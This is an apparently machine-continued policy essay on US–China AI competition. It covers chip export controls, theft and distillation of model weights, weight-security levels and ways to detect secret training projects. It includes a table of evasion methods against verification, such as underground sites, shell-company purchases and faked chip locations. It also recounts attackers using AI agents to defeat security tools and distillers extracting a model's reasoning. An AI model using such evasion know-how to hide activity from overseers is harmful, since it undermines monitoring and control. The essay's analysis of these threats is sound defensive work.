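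That thinking became policy in January 2026. BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began judging each application separately. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions: sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips for testing in the United States and identify certain remote users. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's best chips but can still train large modern models, so every sale adds to China's capability, while any resulting delay to its own chip industry is uncertain.

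Beijing's reaction makes that delay look doubtful. Tom's Hardware reported that, before the sales began, Chinese regulators considered limiting imports and requiring buyers to invest in Chinese chips as well. A government that protects its chipmakers from foreign competition will keep building them up whether or not Washington allows the sales. The bans probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but they did not create the policy of self-sufficiency.

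Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. The evidence for near-term delay is fairly direct, because companies said they could not get as many chips as they wanted. The long-term effect is harder to measure, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese chipmaking would have advanced without the controls. A government that expects the decisive years of AI development to come soon has good reason to value the delay. But if the competition lasts for decades, a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would remove much of America's leverage.

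Licensed chip sales could in principle help deter China by giving it a steady supply to lose, but only if Beijing believed that the supply depended on its behaviour. The January conditions concern American supply, chip performance and the identity of users. They do not offer China continued access in return for leaving Taiwan's factories alone or disclosing its large training runs.

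## Digital capability: stolen model weights and copied models

Export controls act on physical goods that someone has to make and ship, but model weights are a file that a thief can copy without the owner noticing. A state can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Threats of punishment are weak against both methods, for different reasons.

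### Why punishment comes late

Copying weights takes little time. Frontier models already took up terabytes when RAND (2024) studied how to protect them, and at one gigabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file would transfer in about 33 minutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. It also describes attackers who used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Neither case involved model weights, but attacks this fast leave defenders very little time to notice them.

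Working out who was responsible takes longer. A sophisticated break-in used to suggest a state was behind it. Anthropic's investigators no longer rely on that sign, because AI tools let individuals run campaigns that needed a skilled team a year earlier. Investigators can still attribute attacks using other evidence. They linked one group, which stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, to Russian espionage through an operator's language, the group's methods and its choice of targets, which included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. But such evidence takes time to assemble, and the suspected government can deny it.

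Even correct attribution cannot recover stolen model weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak, but the leaks would have been just as irreversible if one had been. Prosecution has a similar limit. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A conviction might deter other engineers, but the companies would keep what they had learned.

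The harder a theft is to detect and attribute, the more deterrence depends on defences that make it fail. The earlier inequality shows this with the same invented values: a gain of 100, a penalty of 200, and a 50% chance that the victim responds once it knows who did it. Theft is no longer worthwhile when d + p is greater than 1, where d is the chance that defences stop the theft and p is the chance that the victim detects and correctly attributes it. If p is 0.5, the defences have to stop more than half of all attempts. If p is only 0.1, they have to stop more than 90%.

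### RAND's plan for protecting weights

For its study of how to protect model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 attack vectors, the distinct routes by which someone could get at the weights. An attacker needs only one route to work, so the risk grows with the number of routes. If the defences on each route had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, an attacker who tried all 38 would have about an 86% chance of getting through. At 99%, the attacker's chance would still be about 32%. RAND recommends several layers of defence so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

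The study also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies and similar institutions |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions |

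The top two levels differ in the attacker's motivation as much as in its skill. A leading intelligence service runs many operations at once and will drop a target that takes too many resources. Level 5 is for a model that the service has made its top priority, which is the relevant case if a government believes AI could decide its future.

RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, watching for disloyal insiders, and hiring outside specialists to test the defences. RAND also recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is using them, and considered it the hardest of the urgent measures.

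Stopping the most capable attackers would take more radical changes, such as completely isolated networks for research and physical limits on how much data can leave the building. Limiting outgoing data works because the weights are enormous compared with the text a model writes. If the only outgoing line carried one megabyte a second, the 2-terabyte file from the earlier example would take 23 days to send instead of 33 minutes, giving guards time to notice. The same line could carry more than 150,000 words of answers every second, so the limit would hardly affect a small research group, though it would constrain a company serving hundreds of millions of customers.

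In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. On that estimate, a company that started in 2024 would be ready around 2029.

### Weight security in 2026

American companies have since invested heavily in insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close any of these companies has come to the fifth level, because publishing the details of their defences would help attackers.

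Attackers have also improved. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's investigation used AI agents to check whether security products detected its tools and to rebuild the tools until they went undetected. Defenders used to slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its software. Anthropic's investigators think a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond. This weakens any fixed security standard, because defences that once stopped criminal gangs may fail if AI gives those gangs the skills of an intelligence service.

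The US government has done more about copied outputs than about stolen weights. Its main measures in 2026 concern foreign companies that query American models on a large scale. Gekker and colleagues identified a gap in deterrence that remains important: the US has not declared how it would respond if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights themselves.

Protecting a model also limits how a company can use it. A developer cannot completely isolate a commercial model, because customers reach it through the internet. An unreleased model is easier to isolate, although researchers still need to work with it. Strong security also makes it harder for rivals to monitor each other's projects, which is a problem for proposals such as MAIM.

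### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can be done without breaking into the developer's servers or seeing the weights. CNAS describes four ways a strong model can help train a weaker one. The strong model can write new practice material, provide its step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult tasks. Grading matters because a developer can reward good work only if something can recognise it, and judging whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite takes a very capable model.

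The technique is ordinary. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil other companies' models too. American companies object to large, covert campaigns that use false identities to get around a ban on access. The major American developers do not offer their models in China, so Chinese laboratories that want the outputs often go through resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts. <br>

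In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). TechInformed reported that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct the same month, and Google reported attempts on its own models without naming those responsible.

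The numbers then grew quickly. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Anthropic told two US senators in June that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million between May and July, with a peak of almost three million a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts for other companies: over 23 million for Moonshot in the same three months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in June and July. The four companies' totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic can only count the exchanges it notices.

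Distillation is far easier to attribute than the theft of model weights, because a developer that runs its own service can see what customers ask, how they pay, where they connect from and how their behaviour changes. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, a coordinated shift that is rare among ordinary customers.

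The developer sees less when customers use its model through a cloud company. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model providers, so each company may see only a small part of a campaign spread over several services. Companies have also hesitated to exchange warnings for fear of breaking competition law. Even so, in September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

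Naming a company does not prove that its government ordered the campaign. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. A threat aimed at the Chinese state needs evidence that Beijing directed fraud against an American company, not just that it encouraged a common technique.

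### How much does distillation help?

CyberScoop quotes the three US agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. CNAS draws a similar conclusion, because well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something useless. It also cites Chinese researchers who have described or implied widespread reliance on distillation.

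To support its case, CNAS cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the stage where a model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS says that even a third of the distilled total would be larger by orders of magnitude. By its own figures, a third would be about 8 to 21 times larger, which is roughly one order of magnitude.

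The exchanges were also unevenly distributed. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of them, yet was among China's strongest developers. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained perhaps 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's training set. Sokhansanj takes this as a reason to doubt that distillation explains Chinese progress. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July weaken his example. They do not settle the matter, because they came after the models that had made DeepSeek's reputation.

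A proper test of how much distillation helps would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot attributes the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denies that they came from distillation. The White House concedes in its memorandum on the subject that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

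Delays at Chinese laboratories offer newer evidence. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) links such delays to the crackdown on distillation and the new American rule on renting chips abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner, because laboratories use the outputs to refine models between major releases. Losing compute does more damage to the next generation, which needs huge training runs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Because both pressures began in the same autumn, nobody can yet say how much of the delay each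 caused.

Distillation therefore seems valuable but not a substitute for chips. It transfers particular skills with little compute and shifts some of the computing work to American data centres, but the developer doing the copying still needs a strong model of its own to start from.

### American threats and Chinese replies

The US government began to respond in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum (NSTM-4) accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The first three promises are forms of denial, while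 the last leaves punishment open without specifying what would trigger it.

A more specific bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April. It would give the US government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had conducted such campaigns, which resellers had helped them, and whether any government had assisted. Officials would publish a list of the offenders and vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also choose to freeze the offenders' assets. Just Security defends this discretion because it would let the president offer to suspend a penalty in return for better behaviour. The bill still needs the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president to become law.

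Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that private defences cannot solve the problem. Companies ban fraudulent accounts, and the resellers replace them within hours. The laboratories behind the campaigns gain a great deal and pay almost nothing when someone catches them. The article proposes three stages of punishment:

1. The Commerce Department adds the laboratories to the Entity List and normally refuses licences for them.
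2. The president declares a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. This would allow narrower sanctions, such as forbidding American cloud companies to sell the laboratories compute for training, and penalties for the executives and resellers involved.
3. If the campaigns continue, the government freezes the laboratories' assets and threatens foreign companies that do business with them.

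Each stage would set conditions for lifting the penalties, such as verifiable commitments to stop distilling and shut down the fraudulent accounts. China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American industry cannot easily get elsewhere. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and some have done so within weeks.

The US government has so far not carried out its threat to penalize companies for copying AI models. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government came close to blacklisting DeepSeek over alleged support for those services, but held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity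 List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, according to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the government had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about its policy in November, the department referred to Bessent's July statement.

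Victims of distillation can often attribute it, so p in the inequality is high, but r, the chance of a response, has been low. If p is 0.9, r is 0.1 and the penalty is 200, the offender expects to lose only 18. The victim of a weight theft, however, may be willing to respond but never learn whom to punish.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges from the company in the summer of 2026. This shows that a listed laboratory can keep distilling, and the government can no longer threaten Zhipu with listing. It is not a fair test of punishment for distillation, however, since Zhipu was listed for another reason and was not promised removal if it behaved. The new rule on rented compute has a similar weakness as a deterrent. It covers companies headquartered in China whether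 or not they distil, so a laboratory gains no relief by stopping.

Denial has had some visible effect. Zhipu first tried to distil the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to overcome. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. In October, to protect its models' reasoning, it restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation and separated its models more strictly from one another. A determined distiller may find another way, as Alibaba did when it moved to a second pool of accounts after a ban. But unlike a thief with a complete copy of the weights, a distiller has to keep querying the model, and each new campaign gives the developer another chance to stop it.

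### Is distillation theft?

Sokhansanj thinks calling distillation "theft" leads policy astray. He argues that copyright does not fit, since distillation cannot copy a model's software and AI-generated text has no human author. Collecting a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secrets have to be secret, but anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs. Breaking the terms of service is a weak basis for calling something theft, because the same reasoning would make every minor breach a crime.

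Sokhansanj sees a legal case against the use of fraud to distil models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, can apply to someone who uses false identities to get back into a service after a ban. He would therefore help companies share information and pursue fraudulent access, but would not give them new rights over their models' output. Such rights could hurt small American developers who distil legitimately, and would let companies that trained their models on other people's work stop others from learning from those models.

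In July he acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers obtained full, non-public reasoning, but said there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic reported that several laboratories had extracted Claude's reasoning despite measures to prevent it. OpenAI has said it disrupted a similar effort, which it linked partly to people associated with Moonshot. A trade-secret claim now looks stronger, although a court would still have to decide whether reasoning that a model writes out on request counts as secret.

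The two sides disagree less about what to do than their language suggests. To put a company on the Entity List, the American government needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy, so it can punish distillation without proving theft. Just Security itself calls trade-secret law an uncertain basis for sanctions and criminal charges against people in China hard to enforce. Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as a possible tool but doubts that they would stop distillation.

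The definition matters more in talks with Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare, and said that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That offer means little while the two governments disagree about what theft is. A red line against using false identities and evading bans would be easier to agree on than one against distillation, and easier for American companies to respect.

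### What a stolen model is worth

The value of a stolen model depends on how it compares with open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its own index of model capability.

How far open models lag behind depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Dangerous skills may also spread more slowly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot released the much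 stronger Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but American and British government evaluators still judged its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

So a thief who stole the weights of a model already on sale would usually gain a lead of only a few months over the models it could download. A shorter lead lowers G, the gain from theft, and makes deterrence easier. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of attribution, defences had to stop 90% of attempts when G was 100. If G is 30, stopping two-thirds of them is enough.

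In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money selling access to a stolen model, but sees real value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally to speed up research. His example is a model that makes AI research five times faster. A state that stole such a model and got the full benefit could do 15 months of research in three months. Waiting for an open-weight model instead would not make up that time.

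Such a thief would have good reason to hide the theft. A developer can train a model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, then use that phrase to check whether a publicly available service is running its weights. This works only if the thief lets outsiders use the model. Banerjee also suggests that a thief may get only one chance, because the victim and its competitors would tighten their security afterwards. If so, a patient intelligence service would ignore today's products and wait for a model that accelerates research. Developers therefore have good reason to put security in place before they build such a model.

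Research methods may be more valuable than model weights, and they are harder to protect. Stolen weights reveal a model's architecture, the structure that organises its calculations, but little about how the developer trained it. RAND focused on weights partly because an architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and because many employees need to know it. Bandwidth limits can slow the theft of terabytes of weights, but they can't stop an employee from taking this knowledge to a new job.

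### Physical and digital capability compared

The table sets these digital targets beside factories and chips. Its entries describe typical cases.

| | Location | Countability | Speed of taking | Attribution | Recovery | Deterrence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Fixed and known | Easy | Days or longer, by invasion or legal order | Obvious | Possible if they survive | Denial by disabling them, backed by punishment |
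| Chips | Known in large data centres, uncertain after smuggling | Good at the factory, worse after resale | Hours for a host government, months for smugglers | Clear for a host government, harder for smugglers | Possible | Denial through licences and control of supplies, plus punishment |
| Weights | Anywhere someone keeps a copy | Impossible once copies spread | Minutes to days once a thief has access | Slow and hard to prove in public | Impossible to confirm | Mostly denial through security |
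| Research methods | In documents and people's heads | Impossible | One conversation, or years of recruitment | Hard, since a rival may have made the same discovery | Impossible | Denial through vetting and limited access, plus prosecution of individuals |
| Model outputs | Held by whoever collected them | The developer can count exchanges it detects | Weeks or months | Often good for the company, weaker for its government | Impossible, but the developer can cut off more | Denial through access controls, plus punishment of repeated campaigns |

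Real cases can combine several rows. For example, a state might steal a frontier model's weights but have few advanced chips. RAND lists only two requirements for using stolen weights: knowledge of the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. If one copy needed 20 chips, a state with 2,000 could run 100 copies and one with 200,000 could run 10,000. A hundred copies might be enough for a team of hackers, or for producing material to train a smaller model, but they would not transform an economy or automate a large research programme. Banerjee uses Russia as an example of a state without the computing infrastructure to compete commercially with a stolen model.

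Controlling chips is therefore a second way to deny rivals a model's capabilities, and it still works after the weights are stolen, because the thief needs chips to run many copies of the model. If the thief rents them abroad, suppliers can investigate it and cut it off. Chip controls hinder China, which already has a large stock of chips, much less than Russia, and they don't protect against a thief who needs only a few copies.

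RAND notes that once a developer has openly published a model's weights, securing particular copies is pointless, and there is nobody left to deter from taking them. Publication also lowers the value of stealing any model that is not clearly better than the published one. But it can spread capabilities copied from another developer's model. If a Chinese laboratory distils an American model and publishes the result, its competitors can learn from the published model without contacting the American company, and sanctions on the first laboratory will not stop them.

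The supply of open models also depends on governments. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of export controls, and required exporters to register transfers in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear what would count as exporting a model. If China kept its best models in the country, other countries would lose their free alternative to closed frontier models, and stealing weights would become more valuable. Some of the weights worth stealing would then be Chinese, and China might have to deter the United States from stealing them.

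## Detecting a secret training project from outside

A state that already has enough chips can train a frontier model without stealing or importing anything. The threat of a response deters it from training in secret only if it expects its rivals to find out. Rivals can attribute a secret project more easily than a cyberattack, because a data centre has to stand on some state's territory, but detecting the project is harder than attributing it, especially when no agreement lets inspectors in.

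### What a rival can observe without permission

Electricity use is the main sign of a large project. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate a site's power capacity and opening date. It estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies, which have better satellites and can intercept communications, presumably find more. But most owners of the sites in a public database had no strong reason to hide them.

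Outside observers can locate a data centre without learning what it is used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because companies sometimes keep rental deals secret. A state could therefore secretly train a model in a known data centre.

Customs and bank records can show chips or money going to an unexplained buyer. Staff movements are also informative, because few people have the necessary skills. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. An intelligence service can watch where they work, read their messages or recruit them. Scher still thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its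 only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

Insiders can reveal information that satellite images cannot show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects through their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. The American scheme's record may be too encouraging, because an engineer who exposes a state's secret programme risks far more than a banker who reports fraud. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

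*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of ten detection methods, grouped into three classes. National technical means are monitoring tools that a state can use without permission from the state it observes. Access-dependent methods require the observed state to admit inspectors. Hardware-dependent methods require chipmakers to build checks into their products.

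| Class | Method | What it could reveal | One way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground |
| | Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Keep the organisation small |
| | Energy monitoring | Unusual power use | Put the data centre in a power plant |
| | Customs data | Unexplained chip imports | Use older or home-made chips |
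| | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data-centre inspections | Forbidden chips or training runs | Hide hardware or falsify logs |
| | Chip-factory inspections | The number and type of chips produced | Hide production lines |
| | AI developer inspections | Forbidden code or methods | Move the work to an unregistered organisation |
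| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Where chips are | Fake the location |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of chips | Alter the chip's built-in software |

A rival acting alone can use only the five national technical means. Wasil and colleagues did not estimate how often each would work, but they expected several imperfect methods to compensate for one another's gaps. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya (2024) similarly concludes on theoretical grounds that a state might mask its power use or its cooling, but the combined signs of a large site would still reveal it.

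### How large a project could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how the chance of detection changes with the size of a site.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What it looks like from outside | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large power user | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Mostly detectable, unless the owner conceals it |
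| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign |

The 10 MW boundary comes mainly from one test of Joshua Clymer's software, which searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below 10 MW.

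Chip counts put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though they don't show that one exists. According to Epoch AI, known companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends continued. A hidden site with 100,000 would have 4% of that, so it would need better methods, stolen weights or much more time to compete.

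A hidden data centre is easiest to find while it is being built, as the underwater case shows. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Once the cluster was running, ocean currents would usually disperse its heat before satellites could measure it, and a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. Construction would be much more conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps half of them or fewer can lay the heavy power cables, and most broadcast their positions.

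Repairs would attract attention too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could more easily hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Watching for construction doesn't help, however, if the state finished building before anyone started looking.

### Finding it in time

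Neither study estimates how many months discovery would take, and discovery may be useless if it comes too late. Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for "timely detection" of diverted nuclear material, which means detecting it early enough for other states to react before it becomes a weapon. The risk of early detection is meant to deter states from trying. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the agency aims in its modelling standards for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions.

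Wasil and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They want warnings to be early enough that the violator has not yet gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a violation is very unlikely to escape notice. In terms of breakout time, detection is timely if

time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs five months to notice a suspicious site, four to confirm what it is and three to respond. If the offender spends 12 months building the site and four months training the model, the rival can respond four months before training ends. If the offender uses an existing data centre, the rival has nothing to detect until training begins. Breakout time is then only four months, and the rival responds eight months after training ends.

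The time available to detect a secret project can shrink even while both sides observe a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause frontier development, with one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because the model assumes that its compute doubles every six months during the pause. If monitoring had a 10% chance of exposing the project each month (a figure that is not Gan's), the two-year wait would reduce the chance of exposure before the trailing country caught up from 72% to 45%.

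The largest uncertainty is the pace of automated AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the fastest scenario in 2014, in which AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could notice, confirm and respond in that time. Gan's main scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and he also tests a 36-month version. Even in the 18-month scenario, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a rival that waited for clear evidence might have used up most of its time.

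The fast and slow views differ partly over how much compute research needs, which Scher says nobody has publicly established. He cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Other research suggests that several of the most important innovations work differently at large scale, so developers have to test them on many chips. If large experiments are essential, secret research will be slower and will need sites that a rival can see, but if small experiments are enough, breakout time could be shorter and detection less likely.

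### Can rivals judge each other's progress?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks these difficulties threaten MAIM, the proposal that rivals sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four problems.

Outsiders looking for a secret training project may measure the wrong things. Compute, chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new design that put China ahead.

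Arnold's test case is R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop and needed less infrastructure than leading American models. Many American developers said they were surprised, as did senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, inferred that US intelligence had not given them adequate warning.

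DeepSeek's R1 is now weaker evidence that AI can progress without chips, given the company's complaints about chip shortages and the American accusation that it was distilling US models before R1 appeared. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also argues that they depend on advanced chips and distillation to stay close to the frontier.

DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence that outsiders misjudge progress than that they would miss a hidden project, because DeepSeek was a known company that published the model for anyone to download. A state trying to hide its progress should be harder to assess. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes one such future, in which China's most powerful model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours about it.

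Arnold also argues that development could move so fast that a breakthrough might come before a rival knows clearly what is happening. He expects development to be dispersed as well. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and more do so in Europe. This dispersal stretches intelligence services, although the chips are more concentrated than the laboratories because a few large companies own most of them.

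The United States and China cannot monitor each other equally well. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have been lax about security and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits. A report described in Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, supports this view. The United States benefits from the many models that Chinese companies publish, but would lose that advantage if they stopped publishing them.

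Spying can itself cause escalation. An agent who gets into a laboratory to judge its progress could also steal its methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent came to do. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are. A rival that discovers the deception will trust later reassuring signs less.

Arnold's critics can reply that poor visibility is a danger of any AI race. Even without a policy of deterrence, governments would watch each other, and one could panic over a harmless project and attack. This follows from Hendrycks and Khoja's view that no superpower would stand by while a rival pulled irreversibly ahead. If the critics are right, better monitoring is worthwhile whatever policy a government adopts.

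That is true, but a standing threat of sabotage can make mistakes more likely to end in an attack. Officials with plans ready can act on an alarm sooner, and each side has more reason to hide harmless work that might look like a target. Arnold wants to improve MAIM rather than abandon it, and recommends watching more indicators, including talent and energy, and setting clear thresholds for action.

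### How often an alarm would be right

A monitoring system can detect most secret projects and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that the system raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a project exists and in 10% of cases where none does. About 70% of its alarms would then be false.

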